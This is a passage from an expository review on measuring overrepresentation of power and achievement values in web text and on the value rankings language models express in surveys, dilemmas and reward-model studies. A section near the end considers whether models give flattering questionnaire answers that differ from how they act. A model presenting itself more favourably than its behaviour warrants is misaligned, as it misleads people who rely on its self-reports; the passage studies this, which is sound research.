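overrepresentation = ln (value's share in the corpus ÷ value's share in text by the surveyed population, reweighted)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero when the shares are equal, positive when the corpus has more of the value, and negative when it has less. The logarithm makes doubling and halving equally large, at +0.69 and −0.69. It also lets us add the effects of separate causes.

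Suppose a corpus gives achievement 16 per cent of its value mentions and power 9 per cent. These figures are invented. For the benchmark, take the stories about a positive experience and a challenge, in which the shares were 19 and 5 per cent:

achievement: ln (0.16 ÷ 0.19) = −0.17

power: ln (0.09 ÷ 0.05) = +0.59

The corpus underrepresents achievement by about a sixth and overrepresents power by 80 per cent. Compared with an even split of 10 per cent per value, the same corpus would appear to have too much achievement and slightly too little power.

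The benchmark has a margin of error because it comes from only 106 students. Given how much they differed, the 95 per cent interval for power's share runs from about 4 to 6 per cent, so the result for power could be anywhere from +0.4 to +0.8. The result for achievement could be anywhere from about −0.3 to just below zero.

Shares also depend on each other, since they sum to 100 per cent. Achievement may look low in a corpus only because another value has a larger share. Subtracting one value's result from another's avoids this problem. For power and achievement, the difference is 0.59 − (−0.17) = 0.76, so the ratio of power to achievement is about 2.1 times as high in the corpus as in the students' stories, regardless of the other eight values' shares.

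#### Reweighting

The definition calls for reweighting because volunteers rarely resemble the public. Only 31 of the 106 students (29 per cent) were men. For the sample to represent a population that is half male, each man's text would have to count 1.71 times and each woman's 0.71 times.

If 7 per cent of the men's value words and 4 per cent of the women's had been about power, the unweighted average would be about 5 per cent and the reweighted average 5.5 per cent. The result for power would fall from +0.59 to +0.49. Researchers could also reweight by age, education and the value ratings themselves, so that the writers match the population baseline. Reweighting cannot add groups that are missing altogether, and a sample of students contains hardly any pensioners.

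#### Separating the causes

If researchers also gave the writing task to people who write a lot on the web, they could separate the effect of author selection from the rest of the result. If power made up 6 per cent of those people's value words, author selection would account for ln (0.06 ÷ 0.05) = 0.18 of the total 0.59, and the remainder would be ln (0.09 ÷ 0.06) = 0.41.

Instrument error largely cancels out if it inflates a value by the same factor in both kinds of text, but errors often depend on the genre. For example, electricity and computing turn up far more on product pages than in life stories. Suppose that a third of the word list's matches for power in the corpus are about those subjects. Removing them would lower power's share to 6.2 per cent and the result from +0.59 to +0.21, so this one kind of false match would account for more than half of the apparent excess.

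### Matching the genre

The choice of writing task matters even more. The next table applies the same invented corpus shares, 16 per cent for achievement and 9 per cent for power, to each of the three tasks that Fischer and colleagues set.

| Benchmark text | Achievement share | Achievement result | Power share | Power result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive experience and a challenge | 19% | −0.17 | 5% | +0.59 |
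| Seven central memories | 12% | +0.29 | 5% | +0.59 |
| Stories about pictures | 18% | −0.12 | 10% | −0.11 |

The results for power and achievement both change sign, although the corpus is the same and the students came from similar courses. These results mean little unless the benchmark text belongs to the same genre as the corpus. Gordon and Van Durme expected genre to affect reporting bias, since a sports page covers more matches than crimes.

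A real corpus contains many genres, so its benchmark should be a weighted average of the benchmarks for those genres. If half of a corpus were personal experiences and half were invented stories, the benchmark for power would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 per cent, and the result for power would be +0.18.

But matching can also hide overrepresentation that comes from the mix of pages on the web. If the web consisted entirely of business news, ordinary people asked to write business news might mention power exactly as often as the journalists do, and the matched difference would be zero. Most people would still say that such a web contained too much about power. The matched figure shows only whether web authors write about power more than others would on the same kind of page. A study should also publish a figure based on whatever people normally write, which includes the effect of having so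 many pages of that kind.

Some genres have no natural benchmark. Few people write privacy policies or press releases unless their work requires it, and a survey respondent who tried to write one would probably imitate those already on the web.

### What a full study would involve

No study has yet measured overrepresentation in this sense. Such a study would ask random samples of residents in several countries to complete the 57-item questionnaire, share their public posts, and write new texts in genres common in the corpus, such as a personal blog post, a product review and a comment on a news story. Half of the participants would write the new texts before completing the questionnaire, and the rest would write them afterward.

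Few people would share their posts. In the survey that Joseph and colleagues used, 14 per cent of respondents gave a Twitter name, and only about half of the valid accounts had ever sent a tweet. But people who never post are also useful, because comparing their ratings with those of heavy posters would measure author selection directly, without analysing any text.

The researchers would then use the same program to label the new texts, the public posts, and a sample of the corpus, and check its labels by hand for each genre and language. The labels should also record whether the writer approves of the value. Posts from around the date of the survey would be best, because changing opinions contributed substantially to the mismatches on Twitter.

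A study would need about 460 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .13, the figure for power values in the students' life stories. Studying each country separately would require that many people in every country.

Smaller studies already pair text with ratings. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants chatted casually with a language model and filled in the same 57-item questionnaire, and the researchers centred the scores in the usual way. One conversation about a visit to a rodeo brought out stimulation and tradition, while another about guilt over a PhD brought out achievement and self-direction. Chats like these could add a conversational genre to the benchmark, although people may tell a chatbot things they would never post.

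### Do countries differ in text as they do in surveys?

Researchers can test, without finding any paired authors, whether people write about achievement more in countries where they rate it higher. Suppose that people in every country write about achievement more than their ratings suggest, by about the same factor. This mode gap then cancels out when researchers compare two countries, so people in the country with the higher rating should still write about achievement more. If they don't, either the mode gap varies between countries or at least one of the measures is poor.

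The Reddit comparison by Borenstein and colleagues was a test of this kind, and it found no relationship for achievement or power. They looked for communities belonging to the survey's 49 cultural groups, found some for 41 and kept the 32 countries with enough text. From each country they sampled up to 2,000 posts and 2,000 comments in the national language and machine-translated them into English. The ten correlations ranged from −.31 for benevolence to .22 for tradition.

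Suggested explanations are that Reddit users differ from survey respondents and that people online mostly react to things instead of reflecting on them. Weak measurement is another possible explanation. When two annotators judged whether posts were for or against power, their agreement was only .30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey averages are also hard to compare between countries.

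Noise on both sides shrinks a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the text measure × reliability of the survey measure)

If the true correlation were .6 and both measures had a reliability of .5, the observed correlation would be about .3. A test with 32 countries has a good chance of detecting only correlations of nearly .5 or more, so a moderate link between what people in a country value and what they write could still exist.

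Other kinds of text do differ between countries in the expected direction. *Measuring Culture Outside the Head* (Morling and Lamoreaux, 2008) reviewed studies of "cultural products" such as advertisements and popular texts. Products from Western countries, mostly the United States, were more individualistic and less collectivistic than products from Korea, Japan, China and Mexico. The differences were larger than those an earlier review had found in self-reports.

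This suggests that public texts can exaggerate a real difference between populations. An advertiser who wants to reach a whole country may pick its most recognisable ideals and leave out people's doubts about them. But the two reviews covered different studies and different people, and individualism is broader than self-enhancement, since a person can insist on independence without wanting rank. The result shows that the size of a gap in text is a bad guide to the gap in values, at least for this dimension.

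A regional test within the United States shows how much the measurement depends on the word list. Havaldar, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Knowledge-Guided Lexica to Model Cultural Variation*, measured collectivism in 1.5 billion tweets from 6 million users. They started with 15 words chosen by a psychologist, including "duties", "loyal" and "sacrifice". They then added words with similar meanings and removed any whose frequency across counties didn't correlate with that of the rest of the list.

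The researchers compared the state scores with four indicators of collectivism, drawn from surveys and the census. The correlations averaged .41 with the refined list but −.20 with the psychologist's words alone, which would have made the more collectivist states look less collectivist. Labels from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave −.04 on a sample of the same tweets. Borenstein and colleagues cite this study as finding no correlation with survey data, but scores from the refined list did correlate with the four indicators.

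For individualism, the psychologist's words did almost as well as the refined list, so expert word lists don't always fail. But nobody could have told from the words which of the two lists would work. A country-level test for power and achievement should therefore try out and finalize its word lists or classifiers on one set of countries before comparing the text with the surveys in the others.

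## The value rankings that language models express

Researchers have also tested many of the models that learn from web text. They use three main methods to get a model to rank values.

The most common way to measure a language model's value rankings is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Its answers are easy to compare with people's because human averages for the same items already exist. But respondents rate how much a described person "is like you", and it isn't clear what a language model's answer describes. A model can also rate everything as important, as people can.

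A *forced choice* prevents that. The model has to pick one of two actions that serve different values, and researchers combine many such choices into a ranking. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* describes the standard tool for this, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value a strength:

probability of choosing A over B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If a model chooses benevolence over achievement in 75 of 100 dilemmas, benevolence has three times the strength of achievement. This ratio depends on what is at stake in the dilemmas. Almost anyone would give up a small bonus to save a friend's life, but almost nobody would turn down a dream job to help a friend move furniture. Forced choices therefore show how a model trades off values in a particular set of situations, and comparing the model with people requires giving them the same dilemmas.

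In *free text* studies, the model writes advice or a story, and researchers label the values in it. This method is the closest to how people use chatbots and can show which values a model brings up without prompting, but the labels have all the problems of measuring values in text. The topic also affects which values appear. A model that helps with a job application will write about achievement because the user needs it to.

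### Chatbots from 2023 on the portrait questionnaire

Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, gave the 57-item portrait questionnaire to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. Each chatbot completed it ten times. The researchers centred the scores and compared them with the medians of the 49 cultural groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch had surveyed.

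All four chatbots rated power, achievement and face as less important than people did, and universalism as more important. All except GPT-3.5 also rated self-direction as more important. They mostly rated security below the human median, though GPT-3.5 was a partial exception. Some chatbots rated benevolence and conformity above the human median, and others rated them below it.

The wording of the prompt makes these results hard to interpret. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues told each chatbot that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality, then asked how well each statement matched the personality those creators wanted. A chatbot could answer by guessing what a technology company would want from a polite assistant. A company is unlikely to want an assistant that likes telling people what to do, so a low power score may reflect only that guess.

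The comparison with people also shows little about the size of the differences. The researchers tested each difference for statistical significance across the ten runs and charted the test results. Ten runs of one chatbot vary much less than ten people do, so even a small difference from the human median can look very reliable.

### How the prompt changes the ranking

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the same questionnaire to six models: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2. They used five prompts and ran each one 300 times. The basic prompt just asked how much each described person "is like you". The other four asked the model to answer as somebody else:

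- a person with a given name, such as "Ms. Lopez"
- a person with a random age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a character that the model had made up beforehand
- a person who holds one particular value, such as "being ambitious and successful"

With the basic prompt, GPT-4's order of values bore almost no relation to the human one. Of the 19 values, it ranked obeying rules first and caring for close others 18th, while people rank them 16th and first. But when models answered as somebody else, the rank correlation with the human order was often above .8. With prompts that named a value, the correlation ranged from .75 to .85.

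The models differ greatly in how strongly they reject power, which these correlations do not show. The table shows average centred scores for the prompts that included names, with the models' randomness set to zero.

| Respondents | Power–dominance | Power–resources | Achievement | Tolerance | Humility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1.40 | −1.33 | 0.08 | 0.37 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4 | −2.82 | −2.60 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
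| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −2.98 | −3.09 | −0.35 | 1.63 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.88 | −1.77 | −0.27 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.39 | −1.46 | 0.23 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −2.59 | −2.53 | −0.50 | 1.03 | −0.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −2.70 | −2.00 | −0.34 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

All six models scored dominance 1.0 to 1.6 points lower than people do on a six-point scale. Comparing ranks would miss this gap, because people already rank dominance last. With the prompts that named a value, all six models still scored dominance lower than people do, but by smaller margins.

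Achievement shows no such pattern. Four models scored it lower than people did, GPT-4 scored it almost the same, and the larger Llama scored it slightly higher. In the rankings that Rozen and colleagues published for these two kinds of prompt, achievement ranks between eighth and 16th, compared with tenth for people. The two power values always rank between 17th and 19th.

A prompt that includes a name measures how a model portrays people rather than the model's own priorities. The table is therefore directly relevant to the worry that models learn a distorted picture of what people want. These models understated, rather than overstated, how much people care about power compared with what survey respondents say.

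#### Averages without people behind them

A set of model answers can match the human averages even if no single run resembles one person's answers. People who rate dominance highly tend to rate benevolence lower than others do, and Rozen and colleagues checked whether the models' answers had such patterns. For each model, they mapped the 19 values, placing values close together if their ratings rose and fell together. They then added up the squared distances between that map and the human one, so a total of zero would be a perfect match.

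For GPT-4, the result was 0.92 with the basic prompt and 0.23 when the prompt named a value. For Gemini, it was 0.71 when the prompt used names and 0.11 when it used values. Telling a model to hold one value also raised its ratings of neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle and lowered its ratings of distant ones. The models had evidently learned how values relate to each other, but their responses to the basic prompt didn't show it.

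*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports a similar problem with questions from the World Values Survey, in three languages and five countries. How closely models' answers matched people's depended on whether the models answered directly or reasoned step by step first, and on whether the researchers took each model's most likely answer or drew answers at random from its probabilities. A model with high average agreement with people could still fail to reproduce how people's answers to different questions relate to each other.

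### Agreement scores are not rankings

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested much newer models on the European Social Survey. They compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. The count of ten includes one Mistral model twice because they ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. Their 47 questions include the 21 portraits and others on subjects such as trust, climate change and gender equality. They asked each model each question 20 times and kept the most frequent answer.

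For every person, model and question, they calculated an agreement score:

agreement = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of answer options)

The agreement scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 when averaged over all respondents and the questions that every model answered. These scores don't measure how a model ranks values. The hypothetical respondent gave the power portraits a 2 and a 3 and the achievement portraits a 4 and a 5. One model answers 3 and 4 to both pairs, so it rates power and achievement equally. Another answers 1 and 2 for power and 5 and 6 for achievement, so it rates them four points apart. Both models get an agreement score of 0.83 because each of their answers is one step away from hers.

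A model can also score well by avoiding strong answers, since the middle of a scale is never very far from anyone's answer. Wightman and colleagues single out the two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, for tending to choose the midpoint. Power and achievement also have little effect on the total because they account for only four of the 47 questions. Going from perfect agreement to the greatest possible disagreement on all four would lower the score by just 0.07.

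Wightman and colleagues chart the models' answers to individual questions but don't combine them into value scores. Researchers would only need to compute centred scores for the models and the respondents in the usual way. That would compare recent models with random samples of whole populations on a questionnaire designed to measure values.

A ranking of a model's values would need all 20 of its answers to each question. A single run could easily misrepresent DeepSeek V4, which gave the same answer every time to only 15 per cent of the questions, compared with 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

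The models' answers agreed more with those of richer and better-educated respondents. Agreement was also above average for people who spend the most time online and for those who spend the least. But a group's high agreement score could come entirely from questions about climate change or gay rights, so it isn't evidence about power or achievement.

### Are models close to people who want power?

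*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the finding that models reject power. The researchers tested 106 models on 242 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. They put each question in 625 invented situations that varied factors such as economic pressure and social hierarchy, which came to about 150,000 queries per model. They also sorted about 95,000 human respondents into five types.

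The rarest type, which includes 10.5 per cent of respondents, scores high on stimulation (0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1), power (0.69) and self-direction (0.65). Ten of the 22 models in the study's main table are closer to this type than to any other, including nine of the twelve listed as closed-source. One might conclude that leading models share the values of the tenth of humanity that values power most.

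The same table makes this hard to believe. It lists each model's top three values, and power is among them for only one model, the small Hunyuan 7B. But for people as a whole it lists power second, after universalism, although surveys that measure power directly put it last or almost last.

#### From survey questions to values

Wave 7 contains none of Schwartz's portraits, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models label each question with the Schwartz values it involves, and kept the labels that a majority chose. For a question about how important friends are in the respondent's life, all five chose stimulation and conformity, though benevolence would be the obvious choice by Schwartz's definitions. Even unanimous labels can be wrong, perhaps because the five models make similar mistakes.

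The study then scores each value by averaging the answers to its questions, so a value will rank high if its questions are easy to agree with, whatever people's priorities are. For example, if the models had labelled the question about greater respect for authority as power, agreeing with it would raise the power score of people who don't want authority themselves.

The power score seems to depend on very few questions. In two tables, Zhang and colleagues report how much prompts and further training shifted the values of two small models. Apart from rounding, all the figures for power are multiples of one sixth, as they would be if the score averaged two questions with four answer options each. The figures for achievement show no such pattern. If the human score uses the same questions, power's second place may depend on only two questions.

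Zhang and colleagues didn't centre their scores, but centring wouldn't have changed the order of the values. The portrait questionnaires also use different items for each value, so they have the same weakness in principle. But psychologists designed those items to measure the values, and power has ranked last with several wordings.

The labelling therefore very probably explains why power ranks second among people. Researchers could test this well with Wave 6, because its respondents answered Schwartz portraits as well as many of the general survey questions. If the power score built from the general questions were unrelated to answers on the portrait about being rich, researchers should drop that score.

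#### Distance over ten values

A model can be close to a high-power type without ranking power highly. The study measures distance across all ten values at once, so matches on other values can outweigh a mismatch on power.

In a simplified example with only three values, an invented model scores 0.85 on stimulation, 0.40 on power and 0.65 on self-direction. It differs from the rare type only on power, by 0.29. A second, invented type has the same power and self-direction scores as the model but scores only 0.10 on stimulation, which puts it at a distance of 0.75. The model would count as closest to the rare type even though its power score is identical to the second type's.

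The real models could match the rare type in this way. Stimulation ranks among the top three values for all nine of the closed-source models closest to that type. Because the scores are not centred, a model that agrees with most statements will also be close to people who do the same.

The paper also describes its scoring inconsistently. According to the main text, a question can count for or against a value, but the appendix describes a plain average in which a question can only count in a value's favor. The table ranks power first for the most common human type, while the text describes that type as high in stimulation and self-direction.

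#### Achievement among the top values

Achievement is among the top three values for 11 of the 22 models and first for five of them, including Claude Opus 4.6. It isn't in the top three for people as a whole. This is the best evidence so far that models might rank achievement higher than people do, because both answered the same questions and were scored the same way.

The evidence is still weak, because the labels for achievement may be as unreliable as those for friendship, and because the models answered in invented situations, whereas people answered as themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that these situations changed the models' scores for power, stimulation and hedonism most, and hardly changed those for universalism and benevolence. A prompt written to raise the power score increased it from 0.44 to 0.85 in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Asking models to reason step by step had much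 smaller effects, raising achievement by 0.047 on average and lowering power by 0.014.

### Rating replies to everyday questions

Models may have seen the standard questionnaires and their published results during training. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by writing new items based on real conversations. They collected 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o then wrote five different replies to each.

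A total of 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply. They also completed the 21-item portrait questionnaire. These responses, rather than annotators' judgments, determined which values a reply expressed. A reply became an achievement item if people who cared more about achievement tended to identify with it, with a minimum correlation of .3.

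This method can find values that a reader would miss. Han and colleagues' tests of samples from two older collections, whose value labels came from annotators or language models, give a good reason to use it. Only 5 per cent of the sampled items from one collection and 10 per cent from the other correlated with the values on their labels.

They then had 44 models rate the replies in the same way, averaged the results over six prompts and centred the scores. The models gave the most importance to benevolence, security and self-direction, and the least to tradition, power and achievement.

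Many of the items may have been selected by chance. Of the 5,200 correlations between the 520 replies and ten values, 549 passed the test. With 46 raters per reply, about 220 would pass even if the replies were unrelated to the raters' values, so up to four in ten of the links could be accidental. Accidental items would pull all of a model's scores towards its average and make differences between values look smaller, but they wouldn't cause 44 models to share a low score for power.

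A low score for achievement on this test doesn't by itself show that models rank achievement lower than people do, since people rank it only in the middle. The achievement replies might be less appealing than the benevolence replies to both people and models. The 681 participants rated the same replies, so researchers could check this by comparing the models' ratings with theirs.

The items come from real conversations, but the models only rated replies that GPT-4o had written. The test is therefore still a questionnaire, though a less recognisable one, and the models might express different values in advice they write themselves.

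### Choices and stories

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also gave their four chatbots two dilemmas from mental health care, one between universalism and power and the other between self-direction and tradition. All four chatbots chose universalism and self-direction in all ten runs, and these 80 choices agreed with their questionnaire scores.

The Bradley–Terry analysis adds little. The 80 choices are repeated answers to two dilemmas, and the formula cannot estimate a ratio when a model always picks the same side. The choices show that universalism ranked above power in one situation, but not by how much. Mental health professionals are also expected to respect their patients, so a chatbot could reject the power option because it would be bad practice. A choice between a promotion and a colleague's interests would be more informative, and would also test achievement, which neither dilemma did.

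*Lessons Without Borders?*, a study of story morals, comes closer to free writing because people and models each state the moral of a story in their own words. A model's morals can be compared with people's morals instead of their survey ratings, so differences between how people write and how they answer surveys don't distort the result.

The results depend heavily on who does the labelling. One annotator found no value in 35.9 per cent of the human morals, while the other found none in only 4.8 per cent.

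Suppose both annotators found achievement in 8 per cent of all morals. Achievement would then appear in 12.5 per cent of the morals that the first annotator labelled and 8.4 per cent of those that the second labelled. A difference of that size between models and people would mean little unless it appeared in both annotators' labels.

### Where the methods agree, and whether models flatter themselves

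Results are most consistent across methods for power. Models gave it little importance on the portrait questionnaire, when rating everyday replies, and in the dilemma about universalism. On the questionnaire, they also rated it lower than people do, both when describing their intended personality and when answering as named people. The study by Zhang and colleagues seems to be an exception but is not. These results all come from rating statements or choosing between options, so they don't show how often power comes up when models write freely.

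The studies agree less about achievement than about power. The chatbots of 2023 rated achievement lower than people do, and the 44 models in *Value Portrait* put it among their lowest values. It usually ranked near the middle or somewhat lower in the tests by Rozen and colleagues, and half of the models in Zhang and colleagues' table had it in their top three. A self-enhancement score that combines power and achievement could therefore make models appear to reject both.

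The models may rate power so low because they give answers that make a good impression, or because they exaggerate whatever people typically say, turning a low score into a very low one. The table of centred scores helps to distinguish these explanations. People rate humility slightly below their average value, so exaggeration should have pushed the models' ratings of it even lower, but five of the six models rated it above average. They also rated tolerance higher than people do. Someone who wanted to be liked might well present themselves as humble, tolerant and uninterested in power.

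Those answers, though, made imaginary people look good, not the models themselves. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 ranked caring for close others second to last, an answer unlikely to make a good impression. Perhaps it answered literally, as a computer program with no family or friends to care for.

*Value Portrait* provides some evidence that models play down power even when they don't recognise a questionnaire, since its items don't name any values and power still came out low. But a model can often identify which of two replies sounds kinder, so a tendency to choose polite replies could still explain the result.

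A model's questionnaire answers are flattering only if it behaves worse than they suggest. To test this, researchers would need to compare the answers with what the model does in tasks where power is useful and nobody mentions values, such as dividing a budget between its own project and someone else's. Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers are an imperfect substitute for values, and that critics consider them unrepresentative of how models normally behave.

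## Whether model values follow the corpus, the population or later training

A model's values can follow a corpus or a population in two senses. *Resemblance* means that the model ranks values in a similar order. *Causation* means that the model would have ranked them differently if the corpus, the population or the later training had been different.

Suppose a chatbot ranks power last, as survey respondents do. Its developer may have trained it not to seek control over people, and might have done so even if every survey had put power first. The chatbot's ranking would then match the population's but come from the developer's training.

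A population can influence a model mainly through the people who write the text it learns from and those who write or judge answers during post-training. Neither group is a random sample of the population, so even a model that followed its raters closely could differ from the public.

### Why a similar ranking is weak evidence

With ten values, a correlation has to reach about .63 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A correlation of .50 between a model's ranking and a survey's is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.2 to .9.

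Text and surveys also resemble each other. Among the New Zealand students who wrote about their experiences, word counts and ratings correlated at .62. A model that copied the ratings exactly would therefore correlate at .62 with the word counts, and someone who checked only the writing could conclude that the model had learned its values from it.

Only the values that rank differently in text and surveys can help distinguish the two explanations. For the students, these are mainly achievement, which ranked higher in the writing, and universalism, which ranked higher in the ratings, so there are very few observations for distinguishing the explanations.

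A resemblance can also come from how a model answers survey questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compared models' answers with those in a large American demographic survey. The order of the options strongly affected the models' choices. How well a model appeared to match a subgroup depended mostly on how evenly that subgroup's answers were spread over the options, so a model that answers almost at random will look most like the subgroup with the most evenly spread answers, regardless of what the model or the subgroup values.

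### GPT-3.5, web words and survey ratings

Only one study seems to have compared a model's emphasis on Schwartz's values with both web text and surveys. Fischer and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They asked it to elaborate on the 57 portraits from the revised questionnaire, short definitions of the 19 narrower values, or just the names of those values. They ran each prompt five times and counted the words in the answers that appear in the Personal Values Dictionary.

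They then tried to predict the ten word counts from two things, the typical frequency of each value's words on the English-language web and the value's average rating in surveys from nine countries:

word count = a + b₁ × web frequency + b₂ × survey rating

The table gives the standardised weights. A weight of .54 means the count rises by .54 standard deviations when web frequency rises by one standard deviation and the survey rating stays the same.

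| Prompts | Web frequency | Survey rating |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire items | .54 | .63 |
| Definitions | .24 | .39 |
| Value names | .62 | .19 |

Only the .63 result was statistically significant. Fischer and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3.5 wrote more about the values that people rate highly. They suggested that its frequent use of universalism words may reflect human preferences rather than model bias.

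The evidence for this is weak. The 95 per cent intervals are .06 to 1.19 for the .63 weight and −.03 to 1.11 for the .54 weight, so the regression can't show which predictor matters more. Web frequency has the larger weight when the prompts are value names. The definitions row also appears to use a different count from the first row. Its average of 144.5 words equals the average number of matching words that each value's own definitions produced, whereas the first row counts words from all the answers.

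#### Unequal numbers of prompts

The questionnaire has nine items about universalism and three about achievement. A model that has to write about universalism three times as often as about achievement will use more universalism words, regardless of what it learned from the web or from people. Across the ten values, the number of items correlates at .82 with the published word counts.

Schwartz and Bardi's averages for 13 nations reproduce the published weights for the questionnaire prompts, so they can be used to check how much this matters. Adding the number of items as a third predictor lowers the weight of the survey ratings from .63 to about .34 and that of web frequency from .54 to about .35, and neither weight is then significant.

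We can also remove the problem by counting a value's words only in answers about *other* values and dividing by the number of prompts about those other values. The next table shows where four values rank among the ten on each measure.

| Value | Web frequency | Survey rating | All answers | Answers about other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Power | 2 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
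| Universalism | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Benevolence | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

When GPT-3.5 was writing about something else, achievement ranked third, much as it did in the students' life stories, and power ranked fifth, well above its place in surveys. Repeating the regression with these counts gives weights of about .60 for web frequency, which is just significant, and .56 for survey ratings, which is just short of significance. Which of the two is significant therefore depends on how one treats the prompts.

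Even a large weight for web frequency would not show that the model had absorbed the web's values, because anyone who writes English uses common words more often than rare ones. The median achievement word appears 17.9 million times in the web list and the median power word 17.6 million times, compared with 7.3 million for the median benevolence word. One of the most frequent dictionary words in GPT-3.5's answers to the questionnaire items was "lead", which counts as a power word regardless of its meaning in context.

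### Political opinions and story morals

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test of resemblance, although it covers political opinions rather than power or achievement. It compares eight models with five pretraining corpora and with survey answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases. At least 1,500 people gave their opinion on each case. With 32 cases, a correlation needs to reach only about .35 to be significant.

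To measure a corpus's leaning, the researchers searched it for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. They then asked every model about every case 30 times. The models' answers correlated strongly with the corpora's leanings but not with the survey answers. The researchers found no significant correlation with the models' post-training data.

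This is the best evidence that models resemble their training text more than they resemble the public. However, Llama 3 70B, which rated the documents, was also one of the eight models. If its ratings were biased toward its own values, the corpora would look more like the models than they are. The researchers checked 80 documents by hand and found a rank correlation of .68 with its ratings, so such a bias is possible. Also, only two of the eight models were trained on exactly the corpus the study examined.

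Models can also exaggerate what they find in text. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, the morals that models drew from stories mentioned Schwartz's values more often than the morals that people drew. The models overrepresented values that were already common in people's answers, such as security and benevolence, and underrepresented power, achievement and hedonism. Both annotators' labels showed this pattern. If models amplify whatever is common, a corpus in which power is rare could produce a model that hardly mentions it. But these models were finished chatbots, and their developers' later training could have had the same effect.

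### What reward models take from their base models

Christian and colleagues provide the best evidence of causation. They studied ten leading reward models. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Six of these ten are based on Llama and four on Gemma.

The researchers wrote 54 versions of a question with a one-word answer. Half were about the best thing ever, or something similar, and half were about the worst. The reward models then scored words from a dictionary of agency and communion as possible answers.

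When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words such as "love" and "friends" lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models weren't favouring the same words regardless of the question. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect.

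The Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Llama-based models had an average of 2.3 agency words and 3.7 communion words, while the Gemma-based models had no agency words and five communion words. The study doesn't compare either group with people.

#### The same split before reward training

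The split also appears in the language models from which the reward models came, both in their pretrained versions and after the companies' own post-training. To compare two models, L for Llama and G for Gemma, Christian and colleagues gave each possible answer a score:

score = ½ (P_L + P_G) × (log P_L − log P_G)

P_L and P_G are the probabilities that Llama and Gemma give to a word. The first bracket keeps the score close to zero for words that both models are very unlikely to produce. The second is positive if Llama gives the word a higher probability than Gemma does. If Llama gave "freedom" a probability of .40 and Gemma gave it .02, the score would be .21 × 3.0, or about .63, using natural logarithms.

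When the researchers compared the small post-trained versions of the two models, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 word pieces, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

#### Controlled training runs

Two companies' reward models could differ because the companies used different human judgements. To rule this out, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. When they used about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same.

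They repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection. At around 100,000 pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma became small, but a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, kept its even stronger preference for communion. Two reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may also have preserved its preferences.

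These runs show that the choice of starting model affects the reward model's preferences. The starting model's leanings can therefore influence a chatbot in two ways. They enter the post-training formula through P_base, and again through the reward if the reward model comes from the same family.

#### What remains open

The word "Freedom" separates the families most clearly, so the split is only indirect evidence about power or achievement. The researchers report no separate result for words such as "success".

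They also tested words about authority, but these may not show how much a model values power. The Llama-based models ranked them higher than the Gemma-based models did as answers for both the best thing and the worst thing, so those models may just give such words high scores. The list also includes "obedience", "duty" and "tradition", which fit conformity and tradition better than a wish to control people.

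The results don't show that training text caused the split between Llama and Gemma, because the two families differ in design and training methods as well as in training data. To attribute the split to the corpora, researchers would have to show that Llama's contained more about agency, or change the text and see whether the split changed. The results do count against the simple view that learning from the web is enough to fix a model's priorities. If it were, these families should have ended up more alike.

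### How much later training can change

Other studies start from the same base model, vary the later training, and find large effects on political opinions or behaviour. None reports how power or achievement ranked before and after that training.

#### Example answers

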